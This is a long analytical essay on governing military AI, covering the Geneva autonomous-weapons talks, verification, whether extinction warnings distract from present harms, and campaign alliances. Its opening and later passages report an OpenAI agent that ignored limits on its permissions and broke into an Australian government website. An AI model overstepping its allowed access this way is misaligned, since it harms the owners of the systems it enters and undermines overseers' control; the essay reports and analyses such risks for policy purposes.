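They would still miss some of what went wrong in 2026. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case kept to its assigned mission but ignored the limits on how it was allowed to carry it out. A rule against changing the mission would have caught this only if "mission parameters" included the agent's permissions. A drone can't ask for a password, so its designers seldom have to think about permissions.

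### Two kinds of rule

Weapons rules and loss-of-control rules differ in more than their definitions. The table compares the December draft with an outline of what a treaty against loss of control would have to do, since no such treaty exists.

| | Draft rules on autonomous weapons | Rules against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do they bind? | States, parties to a conflict and individuals | Mainly AI companies, through the states where they work |
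| Do they limit use or development? | Mostly use | Development and testing as well as use |
| What could inspectors check? | The draft gives them no role; each state reviews its own weapons | Data centres, training records and safety tests |
| What counts as a breach? | For example, attacking civilians, or using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Exceeding an agreed limit or leaving out a safeguard, even if nobody is hurt |

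Inspection matters most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Neither side had to trust the other, because both could measure the neutrons and agree on the result.

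Nothing comparable exists for AI. The paper points out that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and produce evidence of its safety that experts everywhere would accept.

Autonomous drones present the same problem on a smaller scale. Two drones could have identical cameras and processors, with one programmed to wait for an operator's order and the other to attack without one. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and the owner could change it the next day. If governments found a way to verify which drone was which without exposing the software to an enemy, they would learn something they could not have learned from any earlier treaty and badly need for talks on advanced AI. On this point, Aguirre's idea of a dry run is better than his comparison with biological weapons suggests.

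Unfortunately, the experts' draft leaves out this work, which is the part governments most need to practice. It leaves legal reviews to each state and only encourages governments to share their methods, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets.

Advanced AI may even be easier to inspect than autonomous weapons in one respect. A company that trains a very large model needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, usually in a building that a satellite can photograph, whereas a factory for small drones looks like any other workshop. So negotiators on AI might learn more from nuclear inspectors, who also watch a few large sites, than from the Geneva talks. The paper gives less reason for hope, arguing that important advances can come from small laboratories and modest computing clusters.

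A treaty on autonomous weapons and a treaty limiting AI training would also differ in who must obey them. As the paper notes, governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. A diplomat at the weapons talks in Geneva represents the government whose army would have to follow the rules. A diplomat who negotiated limits on training would have to get a parliament to impose them on some of the country's richest companies, and the weapons talks don't prepare anyone to do that.

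In the meantime, the paper suggests confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what each side may own. Two navies might tell each other how their drones respond to warning shots, or agree on a signal that makes both sides' drones hold fire. These modest measures would not replace a treaty, but no third country could veto them, and they would create working relations between the people who handle military AI in rival countries, which is what Aguirre most wanted from the dry run.

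### What a bad treaty would teach

A weak treaty could make later rules for AI worse. Løvold reports that under one version of the November text, the future instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only where necessary. For weapons this is disappointing, but it could still save lives, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and the treaty could spell out what that means for drones. There is hardly any international law on losing control of an AI system, so there is almost nothing to codify. If negotiators on advanced AI copied the Geneva model, they could end up with a treaty that requires almost nothing of companies.

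The procedure would also be a bad model. Two powerful members, with help from a few others, weakened a text that most governments supported, mostly by objecting to single words late at night. A government that wanted no limits on its AI companies could use the same tactics.

Failing to agree on any treaty might do more harm than agreeing on a weak one, if governments concluded that limits on AI are hopeless. That conclusion would be hasty, because states have more reason to prevent loss of control than to limit autonomous weapons. A state may gain from an autonomous weapon that works, and Russia's delegate said openly that he saw big advantages in such weapons, but no state gains from losing control of its own AI system. Governments could therefore fail to agree on autonomous weapons and still agree to prevent a disaster that would harm them all. However, each would have to believe that the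 disaster was likely and that its rivals were not secretly going ahead with dangerous systems.

One commenter on Aguirre's essay raised this last difficulty in 2020. A treaty on weapons would show that rival countries can sometimes cooperate, but it would not remove the fear of cheating unless it included a way to detect it.

Supporters of a treaty can also negotiate outside the convention, as Løvold urges them to. Campaigners won the landmine treaty this way, after talks under the same convention in the 1990s had produced only restrictions. Willing countries could ban autonomous weapons among themselves, which would probably do some good even without the United States and Russia. Fewer armies would buy the weapons, manufacturers would lose customers, and countries that did not join might feel some shame about using them.

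The same strategy would do very little to prevent loss of control. If ninety countries without advanced AI companies promised not to build superintelligence, the danger would hardly change, since the companies able to build it are mostly in the United States and China. A humanitarian treaty can succeed in proportion to the number of armies that keep it, but a limit on superintelligence can fail if one country doesn't comply. The campaigners' best alternative to the Geneva talks is therefore much less useful to catastrophic-risk advocates, who need the countries it would leave out.

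### Would the Manchester Compact cover armed forces?

Britain has proposed a broader agreement that could avoid some of these problems. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva decision, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

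Those subjects could all apply to armed forces, but none is specifically military, and it is too early to know whether Britain means to include military AI. Its position in the weapons talks suggests it may not. In September its delegate called the existing convention "uniquely suited" to work on autonomous weapons. A government with that view can easily justify keeping defence out of the compact, especially as the G20 includes the United States, Russia and China and normally issues declarations by consensus.

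If the compact left out defence, it would repeat the omission that Aguirre complained about in 2020. Planning agents would be covered least, because the weapons talks mostly leave out systems that only advise, and a civilian agreement would leave out military systems. An American military agent that broke into a Chinese network would then come under neither set of rules.

Requiring governments to warn each other promptly when a military agent exceeds its limits would be a good way to close this gap. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a defence ministry would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. An agreement on disclosure would not need a definition of an autonomous weapon or laboratory inspections. States have some practice at this. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accident that could lead to the detonation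 of a nuclear weapon.

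## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from people being killed now?

Treaties and safety tests require attention from officials and support from voters or donors. Critics of catastrophic-risk advocates say that talk of extinction takes up this limited attention, so governments neglect the military AI that already helps to kill people.

The objection is that people would pay more attention to today's killings if they heard less about extinction. This goes further than saying that fears of extinction are exaggerated or that military AI gets too little attention, because both could be true without either affecting the other. Someone can make this objection without dismissing distant dangers. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on accountability instead of AGI.

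The answer may differ for the public, policymakers and funders. People can worry about both drones and extinction, but a minister hosting an AI summit has to choose what goes on the agenda, and a foundation that gives money to one group has less to give to others.

### Weapons that AI might help to make

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the objection as it applies to military AI. It begins with the fear that general-purpose models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Policymakers expected larger models to be more dangerous in this way, so they based rules on the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.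 Almost no model had reached the main threshold when the paper appeared, so armed forces could use existing models for surveillance and targeting without triggering the requirements.

The rules also did not address the models' training data. Developers train commercial models partly on personal information from websites and data brokers, and attackers can recover some of it by questioning a model. Khlaaf and her co-authors fear that armies will use such information to find and target people. Their main evidence that this can be deadly is Lavender and two other Israeli systems, Gospel and Where's Daddy, though they note that none of these is a general-purpose model. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Whittaker adds that Ukraine could not build a Lavender because it lacks such detailed surveillance data on Russia's population. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude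 that governments may need to keep both personal data and military systems separate from commercial models.

The paper makes a good case that rules based on computing power miss targeting systems. Its claim that fear of AI-made weapons caused the omission is less convincing. Governments often exempt their armed forces from AI rules, as the European Union and South Korea have done, and they would have reasons to do so even if nobody had ever mentioned bioweapons. Biden's order also required a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses, so it did not overlook them.

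Later events also don't fit well with the claim that worry about catastrophic weapons crowded out limits on targeting. If it had, such limits should have become easier to adopt after Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Instead, the Pentagon told officials in its January 2026 strategy to deploy new models faster. Many other things changed with the government, so this is only weak evidence against the claim.

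The paper is also about people using AI to make terrible weapons, which is different from loss of control. Many people who warn of catastrophic risk worry about both, but if fear of one led to a rule that leaves out targeting, that does not show that fear of the other has the same effect.

### What "safe" means to an army

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a different complaint, that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has weakened the standards for military AI. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and that in a democracy society should decide how much danger to accept. For nuclear power he recommended a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers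 can then try to show that a particular plant stays below that limit.

Nobody has agreed on a limit like this for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgements and changed the meaning of technical terms. In established safety engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Some AI developers now use the term for an argument that a model will not undermine its makers' safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. These developers do not say how likely either outcome would have to be for a model to fail the assessment. An officer who hears that a model has a safety case may think it has passed a much stricter test than it has.

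The older standards set strict numerical limits on failure. On one common scale, the weakest level allows a safety system to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the strongest allows 0.01% at most. Lavender's error rate of about 10% would put it at the bottom of the scale. The comparison is rough, because engineers designed the scale for systems such as emergency shutdowns, but it gives an idea of the gap between those standards and the ones applied to Lavender.

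The paper cites Task Force Lima as evidence that standards have slipped. This Pentagon group, meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI, assessed general capabilities rather than applying the military's usual tests, and ended with the creation of a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The paper also cites Israel's use of general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that such models do poorly in Arabic.

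Khlaaf and Myers West are right about the vocabulary. A model that never deceives its developers can still mistranslate a phone call and get someone killed. However, they treat the arms race and existential risk as a single justification, when the two usually support opposite policies. Officials have a reason to skip tests if they fear losing to China, but to add them if they fear extinction.

Fear of extinction could still lower standards if it made the race more intense. Undark suggests that policymakers who hear that AI might threaten humanity may decide that they had better not let China get it first. Some people surely reason this way, but the Future of Life Institute hears the same warning and opposes the race. Khlaaf and Myers West give no example of an official who waived a military test out of fear of extinction. They quote JD Vance, the American vice-president, dismissing "hand-wringing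 about safety", and argue that the new meaning of "safety" made it easier to dismiss. That may be so, but his dismissal suggests that he was not acting on a fear of extinction.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts the public comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

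Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

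The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted P-value, in brackets, is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

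| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one of the seven results suggests that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not replicate it. However, the third study had no British participants, so it could not rule out an effect confined to Britain. The only clearly significant result was in the opposite direction. In the first study, extinction headlines made people think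 AI was more capable of causing immediate harm too.

The title of a forum post about the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is a little too strong. The experiments give good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less worried about immediate harms, but only patchy evidence that they make people more worried.

Hoes and Gilardi's results also can't settle the dispute about military AI. The immediate harms they discuss include biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, and talk of extinction may affect people's worry about losing a job quite differently from their concern for strangers in Gaza. Reading five headlines in a survey is also far less exposure than years of news coverage. And survey respondents can rate one danger as serious without lowering their rating of another, whereas an editor with room for one story about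 AI has to leave the others out.

People can pay less attention to a threat without worrying about it less. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked surveys, news and Twitter in the United States, Italy and China at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. As the pandemic took up more attention, climate change got less, but people did not become less worried about it. Similarly, talk of extinction might lead people to read and talk less about killer drones, even if they say they are just as troubled by them when asked. But a pandemic that closed schools and killed people's relatives competes for attention far more strongly than a debate about superintelligence, so any effect of extinction talk is probably much smaller.

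Warnings of extinction have not held the public's attention, which is another reason to doubt that they have taken much of it from people being killed now. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and struggle to imagine exponential growth.

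### Worried people who support military AI

Even if talk of extinction did not reduce concern about AI, that concern might not help the people whom military AI endangers. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

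The results are only partly encouraging for humanitarian campaigners. The fully autonomous system got the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

People's general view of AI best predicted their support for the six uses. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support overall, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. The risk scale covered unemployment and voter manipulation as well as loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, so the result doesn't isolate fear of extinction.

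The pattern also held for the fully autonomous system. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported it less, while people who saw AI as riskier supported it more. The two associations were about equally strong.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Others may think AI is important, and so rate both its risks and its uses highly. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these explanations or show that worry causes support. Still, the result challenges the assumption that frightening people about AI will turn them against autonomous weapons. If the first explanation is right, extinction talk could harm humanitarian campaigns even if it distracts nobody, by persuading people that AI is so powerful that their country needs it for war.

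### Policymakers and funders

Good evidence about policymakers is harder to find. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House and Downing Street by 2023, while Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers tend to dismiss it. Both can be true, because a prime minister may give a speech on a subject that most officials ignore.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, test the distraction argument most systematically. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. They break the argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: attracting hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist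 yet. For each, they ask whether the effect is real, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues' main example from legislation is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs.

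Their examples are persuasive for deepfakes but give almost no evidence about war. A politician could attend to both deepfakes and extinction and still ignore military targeting. This may even be the usual pattern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords committee's warning that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers. The article lists cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation as the near-term security risks that should concern them instead, but it omits armies' use of AI to choose whom to kill.

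Different officials also tend to handle the two subjects. Diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva long before the extinction statement of May 2023, and they continued afterwards. The Russian and American delegations that weakened the text in November 2026 were paying close attention to it, and their objections explain the result better than distraction does.

No published study seems to have measured whether extinction talk changed how much time legislators or officials spend on military AI. For legislatures that publish their hearings, researchers could fairly easily count the hearings on targeting and autonomous weapons before and after the spring of 2023. Changes in the number of wars would make the result hard to interpret, but it would be better evidence than the anecdotes people now exchange.

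There is even less evidence about funders. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave more than $1 million each to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute. These grants show that funding for work on present harms continued that summer, but not whether it would have grown faster without the talk of extinction, and neither organisation works mainly on weapons. There appears to be no public comparison of what donors gave to work on military AI before and after extinction became a prominent cause. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats funding and regulatory attention as open questions that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do not answer.

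Some funders do have to choose between the two causes. A foundation might, for example, have enough money for only one of two projects, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers or a team that investigates drone strikes. But if the laboratory's money would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, the drone investigators lost nothing.

### Victims or warnings

Catastrophic-risk advocates have a reply that doesn't depend on any of this evidence. If autonomous weapons and loss of control are stages of one process, anyone who fears the later stage has an extra reason to stop the killing now. Few advocates spell this out, but some act on a similar idea. An essay in TIME, for instance, lists avoiding lethal autonomous weapons among measures against AI's risks, alongside audits that might catch systems subverting human control.

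The reply is reassuring only if the extra reason leads people to care about the right victims, and two strikes from 2026 suggest that it may not. The missile that hit the school in Minab killed far more people than the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but apparently because of an old database entry. An advocate looking for early signs of machines escaping human control would learn a little from Zaporizhzhia and almost nothing from Minab. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website killed nobody, but it would interest them more than either strike. If advocates focus on the events that reveal the most about future AI, the pupils killed in Minab will get the least attention.

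The two kinds of concern also lead to different requests. Someone who cared about the dead in Minab for their own sake would want an inquiry, compensation for their families and a check on other old entries in the database. Someone who saw the deaths as a warning might ask whether a language model was involved, and lose interest after learning that the records were at fault. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a harsh description of this attitude among wealthy countries, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

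That is unfair to many advocates, because a person can have two reasons to care about the same death. A doctor who studies a fatal infection to prevent an epidemic may also grieve for the patient. Concern about extinction also does not require valuing present lives less. With about eight billion people alive, a project that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. An advocate can count every death in Minab in full and still conclude that the project matters more. But the same calculation will favour the future nearly every time, provided that somebody can name a small probability, so present deaths will rarely determine where the money goes.

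Humanitarian campaigners face a milder version of the problem. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike on Minab, where people chose the target, and campaigners for such a treaty have their own reasons to talk more about Zaporizhzhia. Every campaign selects victims who illustrate its cause, but the humanitarian cause is harm to people in war, which covers a much larger share of the victims.

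The continuum can also be read in the opposite direction. Noema argues that work on present concerns, including military misuse of AI, can unite different groups and help prevent longer-term existential risks. It notes that a flawed and not very intelligent system could cause a catastrophe if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. On this reading, catastrophic-risk advocates should spend more of their effort on the systems armies already use, which would also make future AI safer. They can't easily reject this reading, because it relies on the same links between present and future as their own argument. But it gives them no reason to care about deaths like those in Minab, where better records would have saved the school without making future AI safer. Support for an inquiry into that strike would have to come from concern for the people it killed.

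## Does joint campaigning serve both causes or absorb one into the other?

Catastrophic-risk advocates and humanitarian campaigners can work together without agreeing about the continuum. Someone who fears drones and someone who fears superintelligence may both want a person to authorise every nuclear launch. The continuum argument adds the riskier idea that both groups face the same problem. If so, they would seem to need only one campaign, and the people running it would decide which part of the problem to put first.

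### Two accounts of alliance

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues studied how organisations persuade people that a cause fits what they already care about. They used "frame" to mean how people make sense of events, including what they think is wrong and who is to blame. An organisation can bridge two frames by linking them without changing either. It can extend its own frame to cover concerns that were incidental to it but matter to people it wants to attract. It can also transform the frame, so that familiar facts take on a new meaning.

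Snow and his colleagues wrote about recruiting supporters, but their distinctions also apply to alliances. A coalition against autonomous weapons that invites an AI researcher to speak is engaged in frame bridging. If it began to describe drone strikes mainly as early signs of superintelligence, it would have transformed its frame and would be treating the people killed as evidence for a different concern.

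Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas described a looser kind of cooperation in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They took the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that people often support the same measure for different reasons. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Stix and Maas proposed that people worried about present AI and people worried about future AI cooperate in this way, without first settling which danger matters more.

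Such an agreement can break down over details, where each side's reasons matter a great deal. Suppose negotiators could ban only one type of autonomous weapon. A humanitarian campaigner would probably choose weapons that target people, while someone who fears loss of control might choose weapons that keep learning after launch.

Four questions help show whether an alliance has served both sides: whose specific demands survive in the text, whose definitions it uses, who funds and speaks for the campaign, and what people dropped to reach a compromise.

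### The scientists' letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which AI researchers announced at a conference in July 2015, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It took the standard of "meaningful human control" directly from the campaigners. The proposed ban covered only offensive weapons, whereas the treaty that campaigners now want would also regulate defensive ones.

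Most of the letter is about an arms race, and it does not mention superintelligence. Autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so the researchers expected armies to mass-produce them and terrorists and dictators to buy them on the black market. The researchers also did not want others to tarnish their own field and provoke a backlash that could deprive society of the benefits of AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of 2018 came closer to the campaigners' position. Its signatories agreed that people should never delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, and promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. They gave a moral reason, that there might be nobody to blame for such a killing, and a practical one, that the weapons would be dangerously destabilising. Again, they did not mention extinction. The pledge's web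 page directs readers to the Stop Killer Robots site.

Article 36, the British group that had proposed meaningful human control, signed the pledge, as did at least seven groups listed in Stop Killer Robots' *Member organisations*, including a Colombian campaign against landmines. Elon Musk also signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, who later co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, a paper criticising the focus on AI-made weapons of mass destruction. Musk and Whittaker agree about very little else in AI policy, which makes the pledge a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. It worked because it was limited to one specific request and didn't address the signatories' other fears.

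This is surprising if one expects the richer partner to take over an alliance. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) called AI safety "always our top priority", and most of the $3 million the institute spent that year went to ten research teams working on safe AGI. Yet the institute left its main worry out of both documents on weapons, so if either side absorbed the other here, the weapons campaign absorbed the institute.

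The two organisations also worked together in person. After the pledge, Stop Killer Robots invited the institute to speak at an event alongside the UN weapons talks in Geneva, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists the pledge among the year's milestones. The European Parliament called for a ban that year, and the two organisations gave different but compatible accounts of their success there. The coalition credited European campaigners with the resolution, while the institute credited its own speech and pledge with getting its letters mentioned in the resolution.

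The publicity was less balanced than the pledge's text. Fortune covered the pledge under the headline *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018), which named Musk and none of the disarmament groups.

Famous signatories had also promised less than it seemed. Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation. By 2026 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to its staff, and it had chosen Grok, made by Musk's AI company, as one of the replacements for Claude. The pledge covers weapons that attack without human intervention but not decision-support systems, so none of this clearly breaks it. It even allows a company to sell software that helps an officer pick a thousand targets a day. Campaigners could not easily have foreseen in 2018 how much that definition would matter.

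### Who pays whom

The Future of Life Institute does not sit on the steering committee that decides the coalition's strategy, and the coalition does not name it as a donor. The coalition's *About Us* page names the canton and city of Geneva and the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, through which the coalition receives most of its money. The foundation passes on gifts from other donors, so the coalition's accounts do not show who gave them. Catastrophic-risk advocates could therefore have given money indirectly, but there is no evidence that they did.

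The two organisations differ greatly in size. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, the institute took in $21.3 million in 2024 and spent $17.4 million. The coalition, which became independent of a Canadian member during 2025, took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs in its first five months of independence. The periods are too different for an exact comparison, and some of the coalition's members, such as Amnesty International, have far larger budgets of their own. But a small share of the institute's money would pay for a lot of campaigning. In the year to March 2025, the coalition's small grants to members, for work in at least 26 countries, totalled $232,280, about 1.3% of what the institute spent in 2024.

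That makes an offer of money both attractive and risky. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists finding more donors as the coalition's priority for the following year. Suppose a foundation concerned with extinction offered to double the small grants. Even if it demanded nothing, groups applying for the money would soon learn that proposals about weapons escaping control did better than proposals about police robots, and the coalition's work could drift without anybody deciding to change it. A grant with no set theme, from a donor with no say in choosing projects, would avoid most of this problem.

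### A continuum that runs the other way

Stop Killer Robots hardly discusses superintelligence. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention it, and the list of issues on its website includes race, gender and "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data. The coalition told the UN in May 2025 that people had seen autonomous weapons as a future problem when it began, but that this was no longer the case, given their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine.

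In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, describes a "pipeline of harm" in which autonomous weapons are "merely the endpoint of a much longer continuum". In this pipeline, people's personal data is first collected without their informed consent, then misused to control them, and finally fed into algorithms that can select them as targets. Catastrophic-risk advocates, by contrast, place autonomous weapons near the start of a process that ends in loss of control over AI.

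The difference affects what each side would ask for. Someone who accepted van Rooijen's account would want privacy laws and limits on surveillance, which would do little about an agent that copied itself. Tests for deception and a reliable way to shut AI systems down would appeal to someone who accepted the catastrophic-risk account, but they would not stop an army from buying location data. An alliance built on "the continuum" could therefore break up as soon as the partners discovered that they meant different things by the term.

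However, in 2025 the coalition widened its mandate from autonomous weapons to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, a change each side can support without adopting the other's theory. The coalition acted because of harm to civilians in current wars. Catastrophic-risk advocates also have good reason to support the change, because these systems are the most likely to extend the use of machine advice from targeting to strategy.

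The coalition has also drawn on the authority of people with very different worries. In its 2024 report, it celebrates Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics because he was among the first AI experts to endorse a treaty. It doesn't mention that since 2023 Hinton has been much better known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. In a 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the coalition again cited support from thousands of AI experts and from Nobel laureates. Campaigners are entitled to cite Hinton, since he did endorse their treaty. But using his prestige while omitting his main argument is a small case of humanitarian campaigners absorbing the other cause, a direction critics seldom mention.

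### A call without specific lines

The clearest attempt to put both causes in one campaign is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which work on AI safety and governance, organised it with Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Its signatories asked governments to agree on "red lines", things that nobody may do with AI or let it do, and to put them into effect, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

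The text of the call does not mention autonomous weapons. It lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children and mass unemployment, among other dangers, and warns that people will find it increasingly hard "to exert meaningful human control" over advanced AI. Here the campaigners' phrase no longer refers to the use of force and means roughly that people can still restrain AI.

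In the call's FAQ, the organisers do list autonomous weapons among possible red lines, placing them second, after nuclear command and ahead of AI systems that replicate themselves. They add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any particular line. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily nevertheless gave nuclear arsenals and autonomous weapons as its first examples. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that the former presidents and Nobel laureates who signed the call had demanded a ban on autonomous weapons, but the call was not that specific.

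The example for weapons would prohibit deploying and using systems that kill a person "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". This keeps the heart of the campaigners' standard, but it gives up three other things they want:

- It covers only weapons used for killing. The coalition's research team objects to the word "lethal" in such rules, because it narrows scrutiny to war, and the coalition is also concerned about policing and borders.
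- It permits autonomous weapons that target people if they meet the standard of control. The coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people altogether.
- It leaves out development. The example for self-replication, by contrast, would prohibit developing such AI systems as well as deploying them.

The last difference may have an innocent explanation. A self-replicating AI system could escape from a laboratory, so stopping it at deployment might be too late, whereas a drone does little harm until somebody launches it. Even so, the organisers' example is stricter about the danger that catastrophic-risk advocates fear most. The examples are only illustrations, so a weapons campaigner who took part could still have argued for better wording.

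Few campaigners took part, judging by the published list of more than 90 organisations. Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand, seems to be the only traditional peace group on it, and it had also signed the 2018 pledge. The list includes none of the organisations that lead Stop Killer Robots. They may have had objections, or nobody may have asked them. Several individual signatories had supported limits on autonomous weapons for years, including Russell, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, but all three are AI scientists. The weapons campaign's representatives were therefore mostly allies from the other movement.

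The call will almost certainly miss its deadline. By early December 2026, governments had reached no international agreement on red lines, and Britain was planning to seek its Manchester Compact only in 2027. Even the organisers' own plan would have fallen well short of an agreement in force, since it aimed only for a UN resolution inviting negotiations by the end of 2026, or a statement from a group of ministers launching them. The UN and the Red Cross had also wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by then, but the November decision in Geneva delayed it.

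The organisers and the weapons campaigners also disagree about what kind of agreement is worth having. The organisers say red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Mary Wareham, then the coordinator of the weapons campaign, used the same expression as a complaint in 2018, when she blamed consensus rules at the UN talks for "unambitious lowest-common denominator decisions". The organisers may be right about loss of control, which hardly any government wants, but on autonomous weapons, states in Geneva could agree only to two more years of drafting.

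### The laureates in Rome

A smaller alliance in July 2026 had a more specific text. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes a conference of more than 200 people at the Pope's summer residence, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, founders of peace organisations and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers wrote beforehand that nuclear weapons and AI "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation", which is a kind of continuum argument.

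The resulting Rome Declaration asks for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. It also asks governments to stop the growth of nuclear arsenals and return to disarmament talks. Separately, it calls for preventing AI systems that improve themselves without people, unless somebody can monitor and halt them.

This alliance served both of its main partners. The declaration included demands that nuclear disarmers had been making for decades, in language they would recognise, and a demand about self-improving AI for catastrophic-risk advocates. The AI demand did not replace the nuclear ones or reduce them to examples, so in Snow's terms the declaration comes close to pure bridging.

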